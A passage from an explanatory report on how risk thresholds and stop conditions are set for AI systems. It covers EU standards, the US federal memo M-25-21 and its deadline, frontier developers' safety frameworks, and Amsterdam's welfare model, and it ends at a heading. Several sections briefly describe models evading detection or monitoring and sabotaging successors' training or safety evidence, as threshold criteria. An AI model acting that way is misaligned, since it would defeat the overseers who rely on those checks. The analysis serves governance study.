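The most important standard for thresholds is prEN 18228, the draft on risk management. According to CEN-CENELEC's scope for the draft, it requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels." Providers must have a policy for setting the criteria, and the draft has separate processes for individual risks and overall risk.

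Objective criteria are better than vague ones. A provider can interpret "missed claims must be rare" however it wants after the trial, whereas an outsider can check "below 1 per cent of urgent claims". But a limit of 10 per cent is just as objective as a limit of 1 per cent. If the EU lists the finished standard, a provider with a lenient criterion could follow every step and be presumed to comply, and an authority that disagreed would have to make the case that it does not.

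The draft limits how lenient a provider's criteria can be in two ways. It does not cover managing risks to the organisation itself, so a provider cannot define acceptable risk by what its own budget or reputation can withstand. The provider must also take account of the state of the art, which the draft defines as currently and generally accepted good practice. If rival assistants miss 1 per cent of urgent claims, a provider would struggle to defend one that misses 5 per cent. This comparison helps little in a new market or one where every product is poor.

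CEN-CENELEC's draft standard opened for comment in May 2026, but no overall result was public by early December. Countries ran their consultations at different times. Finland's standards body, SFS (2026), accepted comments until 9 July, and the German consultation ended on 11 November. A catalogue entry from the summer gave the standard's publication date as 30 March 2027. If that date holds, providers of stand-alone systems will have about eight months to apply it.

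ETUC reported that the draft quality-management standard drew 1,288 comments and failed a vote in January 2026, because too few national members supported it and they represented too little of the population. The standards bodies revised it and approved it in June, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

The risk-management draft might change less after a favourable vote than after a failed one. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, to save time, the standards bodies will skip the usual formal vote if the first consultation goes well and deal with the comments in the next version. They call this an exceptional and temporary measure. A consumer group could therefore make a good argument for tighter criteria and still see the first edition published without them.

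Outsiders also have trouble following the work because standards projects are confidential while under way. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards bodies develop these standards. Confidentiality is harder to defend when engineers are deciding how companies may judge risks to people's rights than when they are agreeing on a file format.

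### Can benefits outweigh an interference with rights?

Product-safety rules, such as those for medical devices, often let a benefit justify a risk. The draft standard builds on those rules and treats risks to rights, like risks to health, as a combination of probability and severity. This raises the question of whether a benefit may also justify a provider's interference with someone's rights, and whose benefit would count.

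Suppose a benefits office handles 2,000 urgent claims a year, 100 of them from an ethnic minority. Without the AI assistant, caseworkers miss 100 of these claims, including five from the minority. With it, they miss 40, including eight from the minority. They miss 60 fewer claims overall, but the minority is worse off because they miss three more of its claims.

The argument for allowing the trade is that the other claimants have rights too. Refusing the assistant would leave dozens of people who urgently need help in the ordinary queue. A rule against any interference would also be impossible to follow, since a benefits office interferes with privacy whenever it reads a claim. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows for this by permitting limits on many rights.

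But the Charter's test is much narrower than a comparison of costs and benefits. A limit on a right must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, be necessary and proportionate, and genuinely serve a recognised public interest or protect other people's rights. A company's profit does not justify a limit, and no benefit can justify limiting some rights, such as the right not to be tortured. Supporters of this approach can also object that the three extra people from the minority whose claims go unnoticed gain nothing from the better service that others receive.

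The necessity test often shows that the trade is avoidable. Suppose the assistant misses the extra claims because it misreads claimants' machine-translated letters. The office could send every translated letter straight to a caseworker and keep almost all of the improvement. It would then have no justification for leaving the minority worse off, however large the total benefit. The office would need to ask whether the remaining disadvantage was proportionate only if no such remedy existed.

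Probability is also less useful for assessing risks to rights than risks of injury. A missed eviction notice may or may not lead to someone losing their home. But if the assistant reads a medical record that the office didn't need, it interferes with that claimant's privacy every time, even if nothing leaks. A low error rate doesn't reduce interference that is part of the system's normal operation.

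An annex to CEN-CENELEC's draft gives non-binding guidance on criteria for interferences with fundamental rights and on how protection varies. According to ETUC, a report that the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights presented in February 2026, based on interviews with providers, deployers and experts, shows that assessing AI by its effect on rights is feasible. Even if it is, someone must still decide where the limit should be. The Charter addresses its test to EU institutions and national governments, which answer to courts and voters, but under Article 9 a software company makes the first judgement about other people's rights. Providers would be safer if they set a separate limit for each affected group and considered benefits only after ruling out less harmful designs.

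### What US federal agencies must do

The US rules are in the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo of 3 April 2025 usually called M-25-21. It binds federal agencies as users of AI, so it does not apply to companies, states or local councils. It excludes national security systems, and the intelligence agencies do not have to follow its risk rules.

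Those rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The definition also covers critical infrastructure and strategic assets. The memo lists 15 groups of uses, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects and deciding benefit claims. Agencies must presume that these uses are high-impact if the AI is a principal basis for the agency's decisions or actions. An official can overturn the presumption in writing, and the agency's chief AI officer can reverse that decision at any time.

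A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it, but an agency can argue that the person's judgement, not the AI's output, was the principal basis for the decision. Suppose a federal agency used the benefits assistant, and a caseworker read each claim in full before deciding it. The flag is then arguably not a principal basis for the award. But the flag alone moves a claim up the queue, and for a tenant facing eviction that may matter more than the award. The classification therefore depends on whether the official considers the decision to award benefits or the decision to move the claim up the queue.

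Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results expected in real use. If the agency cannot see the source code or the model, it must test the system another way, for instance by sending it questions and checking the answers. This makes it harder to use a supplier's secrecy as an excuse for not testing. However, the memo sets no pass mark and does not tell agencies to set their own before testing.

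The agency must also complete an impact assessment. It covers:

- the intended purpose and the expected benefit compared with the existing process
- the quality of the data and the capability of the model
- the possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, including the effects of not using AI
- the timetable for reassessment
- costs and savings
- the comments of an independent reviewer
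- the signature of the person who accepts the risk

The reviewer must work for the agency but must not have helped develop the system. The memo requires the person who signs to receive the reviewer's comments, but not to follow them. A signature shows who was responsible more clearly than a committee's general approval does. But agencies must let trained officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level", and the memo encourages them to choose someone who is accountable for the programme's results. That person may know the work best, but also has the most to gain from a launch. Canada's directive, by contrast, requires the head of the department or the Treasury Board to approve its riskier systems.

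Other duties continue after launch. Agencies must monitor the system, train its operators, maintain human oversight, and give people an appropriate way to request human review, appeal, or send feedback.

### When an agency must stop, and the exceptions

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to comply with these minimum practices, and must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that does not comply. They must also have a plan to suspend a high-impact system that is not performing at "an appropriate level", and must stop using it altogether if they cannot properly mitigate the risk. Unless the agency has set a figure, whether a 4 per cent miss rate is appropriate is a matter of opinion.

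Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should still follow the practices where practicable and let people opt in or out where possible. Some exemption is necessary, because an agency cannot learn how caseworkers use a system without letting them use it. But the memo does not define "limited". A year-long pilot in one busy office could process 50,000 claims, and losing a home during a pilot harms a claimant as much as losing it afterwards. The certificate should therefore state an end date, a maximum number of claims and the finding that would end the pilot early.

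The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement after assessing the particular system and its setting. The officer must find in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate the decision, must confirm each waiver every year, and must report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days. The agency must generally publish a summary with its reasons. These are good rules, although "unacceptable impediment" could cover an inconvenient delay if nobody challenges the explanation.

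### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Federal agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, nearly 70 per cent more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The government's consolidated inventory, the source of the figure, includes planned, piloted and retired uses but leaves out the defence department and the intelligence agencies. Agencies classed roughly 430 of the uses, or 12 per cent, as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs had the most, followed by the justice, homeland security and energy departments.

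In 2024 about 16 per cent of uses, roughly 340, were in the equivalent categories, which were defined differently. The number has since risen, though the percentage has fallen. The percentage fell partly because NASA began reporting research projects and went from 18 uses to 425, almost none of them high-impact.

Agencies also reported 110 uses they had presumed high-impact and then decided were not, about one for every four they classed as high-impact. They often said that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the inventory, called that definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test would cover the benefits assistant without an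 argument about the caseworker's role. It would also cover many trivial uses, such as a tool that corrects spelling in a decision letter, so agencies would still need a way to exclude those.

After the deadline FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and compared their answers with their published inventories. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported these results, among others:

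| Agency | What it told FedScoop | What its inventory showed |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | It had complied. | Compliance details for 90 deployed high-impact uses. Four others had moved back to pre-deployment or retired. |
| Labor | It had complied, and had paused or discontinued anything that fell short. | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| NASA | It had removed uses that fell short, and its one high-impact use had proper safeguards. | No completed independent review for that use, and monitoring still in development |
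| State | It had decommissioned nothing. | One high-impact pilot now retired. No information about appeals for the other two uses. |
| Environmental Protection Agency | It was still checking. | A records system no longer classed as high-impact. One deployed high-impact use did not meet every requirement. |
| Energy | No comment | Two Microsoft Copilot tools no longer classed as high-impact |
| General Services Administration | It had not had to terminate anything. | No risk ratings |
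| Commerce, Health, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | No comment | No updated inventory |

Some systems went out of use, or at least changed status. Moving a deployed system back to pre-deployment does what the memo intends if staff actually stop using it. But no agency in FedScoop's account named a system it had stopped because of a test result, and the Labor Department did not say how many uses it had paused or discontinued, or which ones. The identifiable halts resulted from a deadline for completing requirements, and the inventories do not show whether the systems worked badly.

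NASA's entry shows the risk of relying on agencies' own statements. Under the memo, a deployed high-impact use without a completed independent review should stop unless it has a waiver. Homeland Security's silence matters more, because its high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app officers use to photograph people and check their identity by face recognition. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's operations for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings did not accept that as an excuse, because agencies had known the deadline for a year. Many of the practices also date from a March 2024 memo.

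An agency may reclassify a tool for reasons other than evading the rules. A general office assistant like Copilot may well have no part in important decisions, and the energy department may have been too cautious at first. Readers can't tell from the inventory whether the change was justified. An agency that lowers a rating just before a deadline should publish its reason and what the staff use the tool for.

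Waivers were rare. The energy department waived the independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it did not need to because it had not classed the tool as high-impact. Agencies had little need for waivers because 110 uses across the government had been reclassified as not high-impact. Anyone checking whether the rules work should therefore look at the classifications before the waivers.

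### Who sets the threshold, and what triggers a halt

| | EU AI Act | US memo M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers of high-risk systems, and some deployers | Federal agencies |
| Start | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products | 3 April 2026 |
| Who classifies the use | Usually the provider | The agency |
| Who decides what risk is acceptable | The provider | The official who signs |
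| Threshold set before testing | Required, but the provider chooses the figure | Not required |
| Review before release | Mostly by the provider itself for stand-alone systems | By someone in the agency who did not develop the system |
| What prevents release | Unacceptable residual risk or another unmet requirement | A missing practice without a waiver, or a risk the agency cannot mitigate |
| Who can order a halt from outside | National market surveillance authorities | No outside regulator under the memo |

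The EU has the better rule for measured failure rates, because a provider that misses its own threshold will have a dated record of it. The US memo mainly blocks deployment when documents or safeguards are missing, so an agency can comply with a poor assessment of a poor system. One advantage of the US rules over Article 9 is that the organisation using the system must judge the risk in its own setting.

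The EU and US differ more in enforcement than in procedure. A provider in the EU that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A deployer that has reason to think using a system as instructed presents a serious enough risk must suspend it and tell the provider and the authority. Breaking the high-risk rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. In the US, agencies report to the Office of Management and Budget, but the memo sets no fines and creates no rights for the public. A person therefore could not sue an agency merely for skipping the impact assessment, though they might have a claim under other laws.

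EU authorities have not yet used these powers on high-risk systems, so the advantage of having them is untested. Deployers in the EU also won't automatically see how the provider defined acceptable risk. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it, but the risk management records are for the authorities. A council in the EU should make access to those records a condition of the contract, and check whether the provider set its miss-rate threshold before or after it knew the result.

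## How do developers set thresholds for general-purpose models?

The council can hold its supplier to a miss rate because the assistant has one job. The company that trained the underlying general-purpose model has no single job to measure, because customers use the model for tasks as different as writing wedding speeches, repairing software and planning experiments. The company also has no record of failures to count for the harms that worry it most, such as a terrorist getting help with a biological weapon.

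Developers therefore set most of their thresholds by what a model can do. Testers can measure this without knowing who will use the model later, for example by giving it a hacking task on a sealed network and seeing whether it succeeds. But risk also depends on who can use the model. A model that could plan an attack does no harm that way if no would-be attacker has access to it, while a weaker model may do a lot of harm if millions of people can use it.

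### From a tolerable risk to a capability

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced them. They could define the thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk, or in other ways. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that companies were using capabilities, and that nobody knew whether these thresholds kept the risk acceptable.

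Older industries set thresholds for the risk itself. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In British nuclear power, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". An AI developer could similarly set a limit on how much its model may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage.

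Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise in which a company sets a limit on risk but bases its decisions mainly on capability tests. After setting the limit, the company works out how a model could lead to a given harm. It uses that chain of events to identify the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

Suppose a country will tolerate a model causing at most one extra biological attack in 1,000 years. Five groups a year try to mount an attack, and the model raises each group's chance of success by two percentage points. (These figures are invented.) Without safeguards, the model adds 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 attacks a year, or one a decade, which is 100 times the limit. The developer can conclude from the limit that a model needs no safeguards if it raises each group's chance by no more than 0.02 percentage points, and that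 this model needs safeguards that stop at least 99 in every 100 groups from getting its help.

If 50 groups try each year instead of five, the safeguards have to stop 999 in 1,000. Nobody knows the number of groups that precisely, and no realistic experiment could detect a rise of 0.02 percentage points. So the developer describes a capability, such as "can guide a novice through the whole process", and tests for that.

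The rough calculation is still useful, partly because a critic can dispute "five groups a year" more easily than a phrase like "guide a novice". Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit on risk makes it harder for a company to decide what is acceptable after it has seen its own model. They add that the company can use any safeguard that keeps the risk under the limit, so it doesn't have to commit to one too early. But they also point out that risk estimates for AI are highly unreliable, that a company has a reason to produce low ones, and that somebody has to decide how much harm the benefits justify. They think a risk threshold should not settle a decision by itself, and that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set one.

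The amount of computation used in training is easier to measure than risk or capability. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues would use such a figure only to select models for closer examination.

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company meets California's law on advanced models and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

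The new document's definition of systemic risk covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The definition specifies a severity but no probability beyond the word "material", so it is not a risk threshold in Koessler and colleagues' sense. If benefits offices across a country used a faulty assistant and 1,000 families lost their homes over a year through separate missed claims, the harm would probably fall outside those figures because it would not be a single incident.

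OpenAI tracks four dangers and describes three tiers of ability for three of them. Tier 1 is roughly what people can already get from public sources or, for loss of control, competent work below expert level. The higher tiers are these:

| | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
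| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process for a biological one without people |
| Loss of control | Matches an expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evades detection in a variety of tests | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably show whether it is evading control |

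OpenAI has not worked out tiers for the fourth danger, manipulation of public opinion. It thinks monitoring after launch may address this danger better than testing before launch. It also calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests on a model and compares the results with cutoff scores it has set in advance. A low score can help rule out a higher tier, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it. OpenAI then considers other evidence, such as attacks by human experts and slower outside evaluations, and makes what it calls a holistic judgement. It treats a test result as the minimum the model can do, because users often find ways to get more out of it. It has also treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule that out.

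Finally, OpenAI judges the residual risk. If it is too high, the company does not deploy the model until added safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. Those conditions could serve as stop conditions after launch. But the document does not quantify "acceptable" or tie particular safeguards to particular tiers, so two honest reviewers could reach opposite decisions about the same model.

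### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the second if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to invent new weapons of these kinds. The third concerns AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe, because people rely on them so heavily and give them so much access. The fourth is the automation of research, for now AI research in particular. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still current on 2 December 2026.

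For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it will do regardless of what its competitors do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two lists differ. For new biological weapons, it recommends that developers be able to withstand even well-funded attackers, but itself promises protections "at least as strong" as those it uses at the first threshold, applied to more kinds of request. Anthropic expects to meet the standard it recommends for the industry at the first and third thresholds, but makes no such prediction for the second and fourth, which involve the most capable models.

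Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it.

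Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment in only two situations, both involving models past the fourth threshold. The first is when it clearly leads its competitors but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own precautions fall short of theirs. In any other situation, it would "strongly consider" a delay.

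Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, centres on "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. In April the company added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. It applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and its assessments end with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by a service that tracks company policies, an internal body must approve a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable, before any model goes into broad use. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, is positive about the tracked levels and a stronger security standard, but criticizes the governance section as thin and the whole process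 as dependent on the company's own judgement.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies, including Meta. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and assesses whether a model would uniquely enable someone to bring one about. Meta stops development if a model reaches the "critical" level, withholds release at "high", and may release the model with suitable safeguards at "moderate".

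A threshold depends heavily on what the developer compares its model with. If the test is whether a model gives unique help, the threshold moves whenever a rival releases something equally dangerous. OpenAI's second tier for biological weapons avoids this by comparing the model with the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date keeps the standard from slipping a little with each new model, as the caseworkers' original miss rate does for the council.

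### One threshold from measurement to decision

Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a number, and the company recently had to apply it. The concern is that AI that speeds up AI research could bring on the other dangers faster than anyone can prepare for them.

A model can reach the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It can also do so if Anthropic observes AI capabilities improving at twice the earlier rate, or expects them to, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one. If developers normally gain a factor of three a year from more computing power and another three from better methods, the usual yearly gain is 9-fold, and the doubled rate gives 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Researchers who get through twice as much work do not necessarily double the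 rate of progress.

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It reworded the definition in April and again in July. Under the July wording, steady progress does not count as reaching the threshold, even if progress would have slowed without AI's help.

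Anthropic's next Risk Report covered its models as of 15 July. METR had access to private data when it checked the section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR also estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

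With an interval from 1.3 to 3, the rate may or may not have doubled. A developer would already have to act if its rule is to do so whenever it can't rule out a doubling, but not if the rule requires proof of one. The council faced the same choice when it required proof that the assistant's miss rate was below 1 per cent. A capability threshold needs a similar rule that specifies whether the developer must show that the threshold has been crossed or that it hasn't.

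*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic, then preparing to sell shares to the public, determined that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Zinner explains that both can be true because the earlier judgement concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

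When a model meets the threshold, the policy calls for security work, fuller logs of AI development and tests of the model's behaviour. It also requires an outside review if a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold and omits important information. Because the determination rests on future models, it is unclear whether any current model meets the threshold. The policy requires a halt only in the two situations involving competitors.

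Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. It has paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

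In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive presents these measures as voluntary first steps towards legislation he would like to see. So the company adopted its strongest precautions at its own discretion, and someone who had read only the policy could not have predicted them. That choice is reassuring about Anthropic's intentions this autumn, but outsiders have little to rely on if the company's leaders or finances change.

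### Who gets the model, and for what

The safeguards a model needs depend on who will use it as well as on the capability threshold it has reached. Since 2024 Anthropic has distinguished between general access and access for its own staff, safety testers and trusted customers. Safeguards for general access had to withstand intensive attacks by testers, while for the second group the company could rely on access controls and monitoring. It planned to vet partners on their trustworthiness and the benefit of their intended work. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may need answers that a filter against biological weapons would block. The current policy still lets some trusted users bypass such filters.

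In the invented example of five groups a year, vetting that keeps out 99 in 100 dangerous groups does as much good as a filter that stops 99 in 100. But someone who gets round a filter may get only one answer, while someone who steals a vetted customer's password can use the model without its filters until somebody notices.

Developers can base a release decision on who will use a model and for what. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general use, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. These organisations received the same dangerous ability, but they could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers got a similar model.

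Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. If other developers keep to the trend, the defenders' head start might also last roughly seven months.

None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns hacking, so none of them required the restriction. That same month, the company had written into the policy that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. OpenAI's framework has tiers for hacking, but a tier alone would not have determined which customers should get the model.

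In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Its safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). If the council's assistant ran on such a model, a claim describing a chemical injury at work might trigger the safeguards, and the weaker model might miss the urgency. The council's trial should include such claims and run with the same safeguards that will apply after launch.

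A model used only inside the company can be at least as risky as one released to the public. Anthropic expects its sabotage threshold to matter first within AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Employees may also use tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. For that reason, Anthropic's recommended standard for automated research covers misuse by insiders up to and including the chief executive. If an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has analysed publicly, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis. OpenAI's new framework covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might evade human oversight.

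### How much the frameworks commit developers to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of twelve developers. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and backed each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8. The median was 18 per cent. They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve:

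| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The combined scores are more useful. The median of 18 per cent partly reflects how new the field is, and a developer can reasonably say that nobody yet knows how to meet some of the criteria, but not when a competitor has already adopted the practice. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy practices from other industries without new science. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

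Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Companies often promised to develop safeguards later, and said they "may consider" important steps such as a pause. Reviewers could not use such wording as a stop condition for a release, because a company would comply with it whatever the company did.

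Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the organisation SaferAI, scored documents rather than behaviour, and gave credit more for the presence of a commitment than for its quality. One of them, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the scheme that supplied their criteria. They published in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy and Google DeepMind revised its own, so the 34 per cent score does not apply to Anthropic's current policy.

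Vague wording may also reduce a company's legal risk. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. It is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to halt at a stated test score than a promise to act "as appropriate", so a law that enforces only what companies choose to write gives them a reason to commit to less.

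*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) collected responses to 98 statements from specialists in government, business, universities and civil society in autumn 2024. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part. They generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, that governments should be able to enforce them, and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone. Most wanted companies to disclose publicly when a model crosses a threshold. They widely agreed that training computation should not be the only basis for judging whether a risk is unacceptable.

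The survey's respondents did not agree on how to justify a particular threshold, how many there should be, or what a company should do after crossing one, beyond disclosing it. Companies are therefore not entirely to blame for the vagueness of their frameworks, since they had no expert consensus to copy. The survey may also overstate support for thresholds. As Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, asking how to design thresholds can imply that they are desirable, and some respondents doubted that they were the right tool.

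### The case for flexibility

Developers have practical reasons for avoiding fixed lists of tests and controls. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months. The company found that this led its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality, and in 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. The first policy also called for a safety margin based on a sixfold increase in effective computation, but Anthropic could not show with confidence, using its methods, that a model was that far from danger. The company concluded that tests chosen in advance can miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants. Its earlier policies listed the controls required at each level, but for future models it now asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is contained, whatever controls they use.

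Anthropic's other reason is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) accepts part of this argument in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow in practice. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

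Replacing hard commitments with goals also weakens a company's incentive to build protections quickly. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by a co-developer of the original idea, one aim was to create that incentive. If a policy classes a model with a certain ability as unsafe to train until certain protections exist, the people who want to train it have a reason to build them. Anthropic now hopes for the same effect from a public list of safety goals. It will grade itself on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments, so missing one would be embarrassing but would not stop a training run.

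Every company can also argue that it may continue because its competitors are dangerous anyway. If they all do, the industry can take a risk that no single company would defend. Anthropic requires its board to approve the use of this argument, which makes it harder to use casually but leaves the decision inside the company.

Developers have a stronger reason to keep their tests flexible than to keep the consequences flexible. A developer would learn little about a 2026 model from a hacking test written in 2023, so it must be able to replace the test. But it can still decide in advance who may declare a threshold crossed, what happens when the evidence is unclear, and which activities stop in the meantime. For example, Anthropic could have written in July that if an outside evaluator found it plausible that a model had crossed the research threshold, the company would not use that model to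 train a successor until the evaluator had checked its security. METR's finding in November would then have triggered a stop.

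## What happened when systems were stopped before release?

Organisations sometimes stop an AI system before its full release, but few publish the test results behind the decision. The most detailed public record comes from Amsterdam, which spent several years building a model to screen welfare applications and abandoned it after a pilot.

### How Amsterdam's Smart Check worked

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to the city's investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and the applicant may wait longer for money. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

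In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the applications they investigated. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 factors, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators. The designers chose a type of model that lets people trace each prediction to individual factors. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

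The model could not refuse an application. The system's public entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes a procedure in which one investigator checked whether a flagged application was worth pursuing, a second investigated it, and someone from another team made the final decision.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so the model may learn the investigators' habits, the same danger as in the council's fraud study. The training cases also differed from ordinary applications. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Lighthouse, a group of investigative journalists, tested the model with the city's help.

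### Four ways to measure fairness

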